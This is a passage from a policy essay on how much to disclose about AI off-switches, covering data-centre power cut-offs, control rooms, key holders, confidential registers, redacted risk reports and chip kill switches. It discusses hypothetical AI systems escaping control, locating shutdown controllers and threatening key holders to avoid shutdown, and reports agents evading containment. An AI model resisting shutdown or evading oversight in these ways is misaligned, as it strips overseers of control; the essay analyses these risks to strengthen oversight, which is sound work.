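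A missile that destroys a data centre has the same effect as a false activation of the off-switch, and no signature check on the stop command can prevent it. A missile strike would also be an unreliable way to stop a dangerous AI system, since copies might be running elsewhere. A less accurate strike could wreck the shutdown controls and leave some of the servers running on backup power.

Several groups need to know where a data centre is. Firefighters have to find it, and they need to know in advance about its batteries and diesel tanks. The local utility has to plan for the whole site to stop drawing power suddenly. Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages* that a transmission line failure in Virginia caused a 1.5-gigawatt disturbance in July 2024 and nearly led to a blackout. An emergency stop at a gigawatt campus could cause a comparable disturbance, so the grid operator should know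 how fast the load might disappear.

Neighbours also want to be consulted. By September 2026, arguments about data centres had led to arrests at public meetings and threats against local officials (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). Some opponents might sabotage a site, which is a reason to guard it well. But a council can't hold a useful public hearing about a building whose address is secret, and people who discovered the building after it was built would probably be angrier.

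### How much do attackers learn from official maps?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies removed some maps and other geographic data from public view because terrorists might use them. Two agencies that produce such data asked the RAND Corporation how much an attacker could learn from it. The RAND team searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published geographic data. It then examined 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe sensitive sites (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*).

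| Finding | Share of the 629 datasets | Number of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Under 6% | At most 37 |
| Useful, and hard to find elsewhere | Under 1% | At most 6 |
| Essential to an attack | 0% | 0 |

The shares would probably be even lower among all federal data, because the team picked the datasets that looked most sensitive. The agencies had already withdrawn the few datasets that were both useful and hard to replace. The researchers looked at more than 300 sources outside the federal government and often found the same information or better. For example, an offshore oil platform called Houchin appeared on a federal agency's map, a commercial nautical chart and a Santa Barbara County map. Removing the federal map would have left the other two, and boats need to know where the platform is.

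The full RAND study distinguishes between choosing a target and planning an attack on it. Information for choosing a target is abundant, but planning requires details that are much harder to find in public, such as the position of control centres and power sources, the weak points and the current security routine. RAND makes an exception for weak points that are not obvious, such as a particular choke point in a power grid or telephone network. Publishing the location of one could help an attacker choose a target as well as attack it.

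RAND proposed three tests for deciding whether to restrict a piece of information: whether it would help an attacker, whether the attacker could easily get it elsewhere, including by visiting the site, and whether the security gained by restricting it would outweigh the harm to everyone else who uses it. An attacker can easily find the address of a large AI campus, so hiding it achieves little. A diagram of the breakers inside would clearly help an attacker and is hard to get elsewhere, and few members of the public have any use for it.

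The 2004 study did not examine what someone could learn by combining datasets, which was slow work at the time. An AI agent can now collect permits, photographs, job advertisements and contractors' brochures for one building in an afternoon, and individually harmless documents may together reveal where the breakers are. An operator could run the same search on its own sites to find out how much is already public.

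### Breakers, valves and backup power

A data centre keeps running after someone opens the breaker that connects it to the grid. Batteries take over immediately and power the computers until the generators start. Colgan and colleagues treat this as one of five ways an order to cut the power could fail, and the two recent events they cite suggest it is a practical problem. Backup power can also last a long time. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Gottlieb, citing the state environmental agency, reports that the data centres that depended on the substation used backup power for several days.

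Some new sites hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to rely mainly on their own power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. At a smaller off-grid site in Virginia, the gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July, and the operator switched to diesel generators. Someone trying to stop the computers there would have had to shut off the gas supply, then disable the diesel generators and the batteries.

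To stop a site by cutting its power, responders need a complete list of its power sources. If the list omits one generator, part of the site may keep running. A saboteur who wants to prevent a stop might therefore only need to jam a single breaker, while one who wants to black out the site has to find and cut every source, just as the responders do.

Hiding the breakers makes both kinds of sabotage harder, but they can't be hidden completely. Electricians, contractors and former staff know where the equipment is, and some of it appears in public records. In California, these records include air permits and registrations for backup generators, according to Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources*. Residents have a good reason to see them, because they breathe the exhaust when the diesel generators run. But residents only need to know the number and size of the generators, which a permit can list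 without including the wiring diagram or the shutdown sequence.

Secrecy about the breakers also does little against an enemy with heavy weapons, such as a drone unit, though it might hinder a burglar with bolt cutters. RAND points out that attackers adapt their methods to the information they have. Without a detailed plan of a building, they may use a weapon that damages a larger area.

A sensible arrangement would be to keep the diagrams out of public files, lock and monitor the rooms, and give the diagrams to the fire service and utility in advance. The breakers should have large, clear labels. Leaving them unlabeled would do little to stop an intruder who had already got past the guards, and it could leave a firefighter in a smoky room guessing which handle to pull.

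### The control room

A control room is easier to hide than a data centre because it needs no cooling towers and may be an ordinary office with a few screens and a secure connection. Outsiders can report an emergency by telephone without knowing the room's address. A control room is also easier to move than a data centre, so the operator can recover if the address leaks.

A company's headquarters is an obvious place for the off-switch's control room, but its address is usually public. In April 2026, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down, according to court documents cited in Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. But if a company's only control room were in its headquarters, an arsonist could disable the off-switch without knowing it existed.

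A second control room in another city would solve this problem, and the public would lose little if the company kept that room's address confidential. The two rooms should be able to work independently, with separate staff and communication lines. The company could also move the duty between several rooms at random, which would make an old tip about the location less useful.

Keeping the building's location secret mainly protects against people who would have to go there. But an AI system on the company's computers might find the controller by reading internal documents or watching which machines exchange messages.

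### The people who hold the credentials

Criminals who can't steal a signing device may threaten its owner instead. The case for secrecy is strongest for owners' home addresses, because a home has fewer defences than a data centre and other people live there.

Leaders of AI companies have already faced such attacks. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outer gate. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama with attempted murder. They also accuse him of threatening the headquarters less than an hour after the attack. He was carrying a document with the names and purported addresses of several chief executives and investors, according to the complaint quoted by The Journal. Gunfire hit Altman's home within days of the first attack (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov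 cocktail*).

The attacks show that someone with no special resources can locate a famous executive, though no one has reported any connection to an off-switch. A company should therefore not give signing devices only to its best-known people. It can publicly name the executive accountable for ordering a stop and give the devices to less prominent employees whose names it withholds.

Suppose five of a company's 20 senior security staff hold keys, any three holders can order a stop, and a gang can kidnap three people in one night. If the gang knows who the holders are, it can take the three it needs. If it has to pick at random from the 20, the chance that all three are holders is 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18, or about 0.9%. But secrecy puts the other 15 at risk, because the gang may kidnap people who have no key, so the company owes them the same protection as the holders.

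Colleagues will probably work out who some of the holders are, and people don't move house often, so the system shouldn't depend on the holders' identities and addresses staying secret. Each device could accept a second PIN that appears to work normally but silently raises an alarm. The company could also require the holders to sign from different sites, so that a gang would have to control several places at once. Neither measure helps if the gang wants to prevent a stop, since it only has to keep three of the five holders away from their devices.

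An AI system trying to prevent its own shutdown could threaten holders by email or telephone without knowing where they live, so their private contact details need as much protection as their addresses.

### Finding a system that has escaped

Even a complete public map of large data centres might not help officials stop an AI system that its developer no longer controls. They would first have to find the computers it is running on, which Colgan and colleagues count among their five points of failure. People can run a model on far less hardware than it took to train it, so the places that could be running a dangerous model are smaller, harder to see and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

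To train a leading model, a developer links tens of thousands of chips so they work almost as one computer, and runs them for weeks or months. After training, each copy of the model can run separately. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 gigabytes, so a copy would fit on one machine that takes up part of a rack and draws perhaps 15 kilowatts.

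By comparison, the planned first phase of the Stargate campus near Abu Dhabi would draw 200 megawatts, more than 13,000 times as much. A satellite can photograph the cooling equipment that a 200-megawatt campus needs, but adding one server to a building that already holds thousands would make no visible difference.

The July incident was an easy case in one respect, because the agents began on OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The delay happened because nobody had yet connected the attack to the machines behind it, not because their addresses were secret.

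To make that connection, investigators would probably need network records and cloud companies' records of which customer is using which machine. These are rightly confidential, because they reveal a great deal about innocent customers. A cloud company could agree in advance to search them itself when it receives a verified emergency request, and to report only the machines involved.

### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

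The United States faced a similar conflict over chemical plants in the 1990s. Plants with large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals had to give the government a plan that included accident scenarios, with estimates of how far a toxic cloud could spread and how many people lived in its path. Residents wanted to know about the danger, but security officials worried that a searchable national database of the scenarios would help terrorists pick the deadliest targets.

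The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) barred officials from releasing the scenarios to the public until the government had written rules for access. Plants had to hold public meetings about their risks, though small businesses could post a notice instead. A supporter quoted in the Congressional Record called the law a balanced measure that would inform local citizens while protecting national security.

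The government issued its rules in August 2000 and set up 55 reading rooms in federal buildings around the country, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Visitors had to show identification and sign in. They could take notes on the scenarios but not copy them, and could see the files of only ten plants a month, not counting plants near where they lived or worked. A separate service told people whether an accident might reach a particular address, without giving them the scenario.

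The limits make it slow to collect the whole database. One person who wanted the scenarios for 600 distant plants would need five years of monthly visits, and a group that wanted them in a month would need 60 people, all of whom would leave their names. Someone who wanted only one plant's file could read it on the first visit. The reading rooms therefore offer little protection against an attacker who has already chosen a target. They also make the files harder to see for honest residents who live far from a federal building or can't take a day off work.

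A similar system could let people near an AI data centre read its emergency plan, including how a sudden shutdown would affect the local grid, water supply and air. A hospital could ask whether an emergency stop at a particular site would interrupt its services and get a yes or no answer. Neither the residents nor the hospital would need to see the breaker diagram, so it could stay out of the reading room.

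### A confidential register

Officials who have to act within minutes don't have time to visit a reading room or search permits. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would have to find out before ordering a stop: where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A government could collect most of this information in advance and keep it in a confidential register.

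| Entry | Why officials need it | How a thief could use it | How fast the operator could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address, owner and main tenants | To identify who must act | To find small sites that are missing from public maps | Years |
| Contact on duty at all hours | To reach someone who can carry out a stop | To impersonate the contact or deceive them | A day |
| Power sources, network links and cut-off points, in order | To make sure the stop is complete | To disable one cut-off point, or use them all | Months or years |
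| Hospitals and other services that depend on the site | To choose the least harmful stop | To choose the most harmful target | Largely outside its control |
| Method of confirming the stop | To detect a false report that the system is off | To fake the confirmation | Weeks |

The register should not contain credentials, key holders' home addresses or descriptions of unrepaired flaws. Officials don't need any of this to order a stop, and a thief could do much more damage with it than with the rest of the register.

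The register's contacts would go out of date quickly. If 3% of the telephone numbers stopped working each month and nobody corrected them, 31% would be wrong after a year. Checking and correcting them every three months would keep the share below 9%. The agency in charge could call each number unannounced and ask whoever answers to explain how they would carry out a stop. The agency would also need a copy of the register on paper or on an offline computer, because an AI incident might disable the network where the register is stored.

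Deciding which sites the register should cover is harder. A register limited to sites above, say, 10 megawatts would be manageable, but an escaped system could run on much smaller ones. Listing every room with a suitable server would mean tens of thousands of entries, many of them soon out of date, and far more people with access. It might be better to list the large sites individually and, for the rest, the cloud and hosting companies that can trace a customer to a machine.

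The government could keep the register in one place or divide it. Suppose it lists 1,000 sites, and each office that holds records has a 5% chance per year of having them stolen. With a single national office, all 1,000 entries have a 5% chance of leaking each year. With 50 regional offices that hold 20 entries each, and independent thefts, the average number of leaked entries is the same, 50 a year. But the chance of losing the whole register is almost zero, while the chance that at least one office loses its part rises to 92%. Dividing the register makes sense if the main fear is a hostile state planning to disable many sites at once, but less sense if even one leak would be a disaster or if small offices would guard their records badly.

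Encryption could reduce both risks. The national office could store every entry in encrypted form while regional offices held the keys, so that a thief would have to break into both. But in an emergency, an official would then need both offices to respond, unless the government kept a spare set of keys somewhere safe.

A thief with the register could also call a data centre, ask for the right person by name and claim to be a government official ordering a stop. Before obeying, staff should call back on a number they already have or check a digital signature. If the theft was discovered, operators could replace the stolen telephone numbers within a day, but until they could rebuild the listed breakers, they would have to protect them as if their locations were public.

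## When does secrecy hide weakness from the people who oversee the switch?

A government that keeps a register of off-switches will get most of its information from the operators. Officials can phone the listed contacts to see who answers, but they can't tell from a call whether the breakers open. An operator that has neglected its switch has a reason to call the details too sensitive to share, and officials may be unable to tell it from an operator that is honestly worried about saboteurs.

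The argument that secrecy conceals fragility runs as follows:

1. Operators know more than overseers about whether an off-switch works.
2. Testing and repairing the switch costs money.
3. Secrecy makes it less likely that anyone will penalise the operator for neglect.
4. Some operators will therefore ask for secrecy that protects them and not the public.

### What operators know

Operators usually learn about failures first. In 2026, the public learned that some of OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the company seems to have known many months earlier. If so, during those months anyone outside the company judging its ability to contain its agents lacked an important fact.

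But operators can also be unaware of their own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second risk report, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen conversations. The gap affected 133 million conversations with contractors, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A fault in an off-switch could easily last longer because the switch sits idle.

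An operator can probably test its switch more easily than anyone else can. But an operator that suspects a bad result might choose not to run the test, because then nobody could accuse it of hiding the result.

### The price of neglect

Some tests of an off-switch are inexpensive, such as connecting the controller to a lamp instead of the power supply and checking that the lamp goes out when three key holders sign a command. But this doesn't show that the real breaker would open. A full test has to stop a working system, which interrupts service to customers or halts a training run, and the operator may then have to pay for repairs.

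Suppose, with invented numbers, that a switch needs $2 million a year in drills and repairs to work, and that each year there is a 1% chance that someone needs to use it. A failed stop would cost the operator $50 million and everyone else $1 billion. Neglect therefore costs the operator an expected $0.5 million a year and everyone else $10 million. If secrecy meant that nobody could ever catch the operator, it would save money by neglecting the switch.

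Now suppose that public exposure of the neglect would cost the operator $30 million in fines and lost business.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that someone discovers the neglect | Expected yearly cost of neglect to the operator | Cheaper to maintain the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published drill results | 10% | $3.5 million | Yes |
| Complete secrecy | 2%, through leaks | $1.1 million | No |
| Confidential inspector who can impose a $30 million fine | 20%, plus leaks | $7.1 million | Yes |
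| Confidential inspector whose complaints cost the operator $1 million | 20%, plus leaks | $1.3 million | No |

Secrecy changes the operator's decision in this example because it makes discovery less likely. Secrecy would matter less if the operator had to compensate its victims. An operator that expected to pay at least $140 million after a failed stop would maintain the switch even in complete secrecy. Many engineers would also maintain it out of conscience or professional pride. So some claims for secrecy will be self-serving, but an overseer can't tell which ones from this argument.

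### Telling overseers in confidence

An operator can keep secrets from the public and still show its overseers everything. Confidential reviewers can find many of the flaws that public review would. But judging by the table, an inspector who cannot penalise the operator may change very little.

Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, thinks private verdicts are also hard to trust. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of an AI system, so evaluators must make many judgement calls. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so outside scientists can form their own views. Readers could then tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. AI companies would benefit too, because they mostly learn about one another's safety work from publications, and sharing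 details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult.

Her objection applies more to some parts of an off-switch than to others. Two competent inspectors who watch a breaker open will agree that it opened, but they may well disagree about whether the company's alarms would detect a deceptive AI system. A verdict alone is therefore worth much less when inspectors are judging the alarms.

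The independence of outside evaluators is another difficulty. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading AI companies give evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

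### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers with access to confidential material can find signs of weakness that the public can't see. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

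Reviewers of Anthropic's risk report agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That doubt matters for an off-switch because people order a stop only if they learn from monitoring that something is wrong.

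In METR's judgement, people who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. The company showed METR the withheld examples, and it had a good reason to keep them from the public if they showed how to get past the monitoring. But Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, so the public learned about the discrepancy only because the company allowed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication.

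METR negotiated different terms for two reports in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

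Anthropic's reason for secrecy concerns competitors, not saboteurs. The secrecy protects the company's business, and it may also protect the public if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous. An outsider can't easily separate the two motives.

Some of the withheld material would be hard to call a technical secret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and internal versions of the August risk report. The public version described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace of research. The internal version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe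 had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such a threshold works rather like an off-switch's trigger condition, and when an operator is close to one, overseers need to know how uncertain the measurement is.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Congress, unlike METR, doesn't need the company's permission to see it.

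Redactions can also be minor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement helps readers judge how far they can rely on the unredacted text, and it gives attackers nothing they can use.

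### The protocol for shutting down mobile networks

The US government has a secret procedure for switching off mobile networks in an emergency, for example to stop someone from detonating a bomb by radio. Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) sets out how officials and phone companies would cut service and later restore it. Officials adopted it in 2006. The year before, authorities had cut mobile service in New York's road tunnels after the London bombings, with little coordination.

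In July 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the full text of SOP 303 and the set questions that officials use to decide whether a shutdown is necessary, according to the government's court filing (DHS, 2013). The Department of Homeland Security released a heavily redacted copy. An official declared that the full text would help criminals impersonate officials and get round the verification procedure, which could lead to explosions, according to Midpage's case summary (2015). EPIC argued in its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that the public should be able to discuss the power to shut down a whole network because it threatens both free speech and public safety.

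A district judge ruled for EPIC, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the decision in February 2015. It held that SOP 303 was a law enforcement record because preventing crime and keeping people safe count as law enforcement purposes, according to the Justice Department's summary, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015). It then applied an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger "any individual". The government did not have to identify the people at risk in advance, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015), which makes sense because nobody can know beforehand who will be near a bomb. The court concluded that the exemption covered much, if not all, of the document and sent the case back to the district judge to decide whether any parts could be released.

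The judges ruled on whether disclosure would be dangerous, not whether the procedure works. A bad procedure can be just as dangerous to disclose as a good one, perhaps more. The government argued that an impostor could pass as an official after reading SOP 303. If that's right, the verification may have had a weakness, because it depended on keeping its design secret. A phone company that checked a digital signature on each request would not have this problem.

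We can't be sure, because the redacted passages may have contained telephone numbers or codes that officials could replace after a leak. An engineer with access to the full text could have checked this in an afternoon and told the public the answer without revealing any codes. There is a stronger case for publishing the questions that decide whether a shutdown is necessary than for publishing the verification procedure. Someone might use the questions to invent a convincing emergency, but they also determine when the government may cut off everyone's phone.

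### The names of utilities that broke security rules

American power companies have to follow cybersecurity standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises, can fine companies that break them. For years NERC published notices of the fines with the companies' names removed. One notice in early 2019 proposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by a company that journalists soon identified as Duke Energy.

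That August, staff at the two bodies proposed to publish each violator's name, the standard it had broken and the size of the penalty, while keeping the technical details confidential. In September 2020, after utilities objected, they decided to withhold the filings entirely.

Supporters of disclosure argued that customers, investors and state officials can't hold a utility to account for violations they never hear about, or tell whether regulators are too lenient. Utilities answered that a list of violators would show hackers where to look for weak security, especially if they combined it with other public information. Utilities report many violations themselves, and some warned that they would be less forthcoming if regulators published their names.

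The utilities' argument is strongest before a company has made its repairs, because an attacker choosing among hundreds of utilities could save a lot of time by starting with those that have just failed an inspection. The argument is weaker after the repairs, although a long record of violations may suggest that the company has other problems. The regulators could have published each name a year after confirming the repairs, or published yearly totals of violations and fines without names.

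Telling overseers in confidence partly worked here, because the regulators knew the names and could impose fines. But regulators need oversight too. If an AI agency kept a secret list of companies whose off-switches had failed inspection, Congress should at least know how many companies were on it and how many of those had also been on it the year before.

### Zeros on the Minuteman missiles

Even an overseer with every security clearance can be wrong about a control. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, pushed for coded locks on nuclear weapons so that nobody could launch them without authorisation from the top. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks to all zeros. He said that the code stayed that way until 1977, and that launch crews had to confirm, as part of their checklist, that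 no other digit had been dialled. Blair thought commanders feared that a real code might delay a launch in wartime. McNamara was outraged when Blair told him about it decades later.

The Air Force denies this. In 2014, it told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The dispute may be partly about words, because zeros on a lock that nobody has activated are not really a code. But outsiders can't settle it because the records that might do so are not public.

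If Blair was right, the commanders accepted a greater risk of an unauthorised launch to make sure an authorised one would work. An AI company could make a similar trade by leaving the factory password on its stop controller so that nobody gets locked out in an emergency. A briefing would not have revealed the zeros to McNamara, because the people giving it believed, or wanted him to believe, that the locks worked. An inspector could have found out by trying a wrong code on a test lock. Inspectors of off-switches should likewise send the controller commands it ought to reject.

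### The train-brake radio

The last car of an American freight train usually carries a radio device that can apply the brakes when the driver sends a command from the locomotive. The radio protocol dates from the 1980s. It has a checksum, which catches messages garbled by interference, but no authentication. Someone near the track with a cheap radio could therefore forge a command and make the train brake suddenly.

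The security researcher Neil Smith reported the weakness to the federal government in 2012. Another researcher, Eric Reuter, found it independently and described it at a hacking conference in 2018. The government's cybersecurity agency did not publish an advisory until July 2025. The agency noted that the rail industry had known about the problem for more than a decade, and that an attacker would need to be near the track and have specialist knowledge.

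According to Smith, the railways' trade association dismissed the weakness as theoretical and would not allow the tests that might have proved it real. The association now plans to replace tens of thousands of devices, which will take years. Railways might prefer not to know about a weakness that is so expensive to fix.

This case doesn't fit the argument about secrecy neatly. The government knew about the weakness early on, and anyone could have read about it by 2018, yet the brakes stayed the same. Hall and colleagues cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open source makes software safer only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. The railways' overseers lacked someone willing and able to order a test and set a deadline for repairs. Smith believes that the prospect of an official advisory finally persuaded the association to act. If so, a government warning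 had an effect that a conference talk did not, perhaps because customers and insurers find an official warning harder to ignore.

### Signs of concealment

An operator's refusal to give the public information about its off-switch is little evidence that the switch is weak. Suppose one operator in five has a weak switch, and that 90% of operators with weak switches and 60% of those with good ones refuse to publish test results. A refusal raises the chance that the switch is weak from 20% to only 27%. But suppose the government offers a confidential inspection and promises to publish only the verdict. If 60% of operators with weak switches and only 5% of those with good ones turn it down, a refusal raises the chance from 20% to 75%.

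Overseers should therefore look for evidence that a sound operator can easily provide and a negligent one can't.

**An independent body should have seen the full design.** The operator should be able to say who the reviewers were, who chose them, and whether they could publish their conclusions without its permission. Reviewers who have read only the operator's account of the switch cannot judge the switch itself.

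Outsiders should score off-switch drills and choose when they happen, because staff who know the date can prepare. There is rarely a good security reason to hide that a drill took place.

**The operator justifies each redaction**, ideally by naming a plausible attacker and explaining what that attacker could do with the missing passage. Citing "security reasons" on every page of a document is a bad sign. Anthropic tried an unusual check on its August report. It gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model took 24 minutes, and its response began with a warning about its own conflict of interest, according to The Next Web. A model from another developer would have less of a conflict, but Anthropic would have to trust that developer with its secrets.

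Secrecy can have a time limit. An operator might keep a duty roster confidential for a week, and a flaw confidential until it is repaired or a deadline passes. The energy regulator's protection for sensitive grid information lasts up to five years unless officials renew it. If a deadline passes and the flaw is still there, the operator should have to explain why to its overseers. Publishing the flaw then might harm the operator's neighbours more than the operator.

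These signs can be wrong. A small company may have a good switch but no money for outside reviewers, and a large company can pass every quarterly drill by making the drills easy.

### Can an operator publish its pass rate?

An attacker can usually learn very little from an overall pass rate. If a company announces that 19 of its last 20 drills succeeded, an attacker learns that the switch sometimes fails, but not where or why. Publishing separate rates for each data centre would be more dangerous, because an attacker could use them to find the weakest one.

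A pass rate is also weak evidence for the public if it comes from only a few drills. A switch that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 drills in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the operator would need about 300 drills without a failure. The operator should therefore publish the number of drills along with the pass rate, and describe what it tested.

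Very low pass rates are the exception, because the operator has both an honest and a selfish reason to keep them secret. News that a switch works only half the time could encourage an attacker, and it would also embarrass the operator. The operator could tell its overseers immediately and publish the figure after a fixed period for repairs.

OpenAI published a detailed timeline of one incident, in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. According to *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours. The timeline is useful to an overseer because it shows that nearly all of the delay came after the human review had started.

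They could also be useful to a thief. Copying the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a stop usually takes more than two and a half hours, that connection is fast enough. If the company reliably stops a suspicious transfer within ten minutes, the thief needs a connection more than 13 times as fast, which is harder to arrange and easier to notice.

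A fast operator can therefore publish its shutdown time with little risk, and might deter some thieves by doing so. It could give a maximum, such as "every drill ended within ten minutes of the order", and leave out the average and the spread. The time from the start of an attack to the first alarm is more sensitive, because an intruder could use it to judge how long they can work unnoticed, so the operator might share it only with overseers. OpenAI's timeline included this figure for one past incident, but a thief can't plan around that as safely as around a regularly published average.

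## Can customers and other countries accept an off-switch they cannot inspect?

A national regulator can order an operator to let inspectors in, but foreign customers and other governments usually can't. Whoever holds the off-switch can still take away a service that those customers and governments depend on.

If a model runs on its provider's own computers, the buyer knows that an off-switch exists, because the provider can stop serving the model at any time. But the buyer may not know who can order that, or on what grounds. In June 2026, for example, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

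The buyer of an exported chip may not know whether it has an off-switch. Few buyers could examine the chip's billions of transistors, even with the chip in their own building. A manufacturer that controls the firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, might also be able to add a switch later through an update.

A health service might save $100 million a year by using an imported AI system, but lose $5 billion if someone switched it off without warning. The purchase would break even if the yearly chance of a shutdown were 2%. If the seller publishes who can order a shutdown and why, the buyer might put the chance at 0.5% and sign the contract. Without that information, the buyer might only be able to guess that the chance is between 0.1% and 10%, and may buy elsewhere even if nobody intends to use the switch.

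### China's questions about Nvidia's H20 chip

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips to stop smugglers from taking them to China. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits.

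In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator mentioned the American lawmakers' proposals and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

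Nvidia soon made a broader case against such controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a switch built permanently into a chip would help hackers, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. It pointed out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its processors. It accepted features like a phone's remote wipe, which the user can turn on, but compared a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

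Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, which failed in the 1990s even though the government had been open about its access to the keys. The comparison supports Nvidia's point about trust, but it is weaker as a prediction about security because an off-switch need not give anyone access to data. A switch that needs several people's signatures also has no single key for a hacker to steal, but a flaw in its design could still affect every chip.

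Chinese buyers could not easily check Nvidia's denial, and a company whose chips had a secret switch would probably deny it too. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers and to oppose a control that might put them off.

### Location checks since 2025

A server can use the speed of light to check a chip's location. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key stored inside, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The smuggler could only delay the reply. To fool the server, they would have to extract the key and put it in a machine in Singapore.

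Nvidia built its own location check within months of the dispute. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it in December as an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in. The resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, also monitors the condition of a customer's chips and became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

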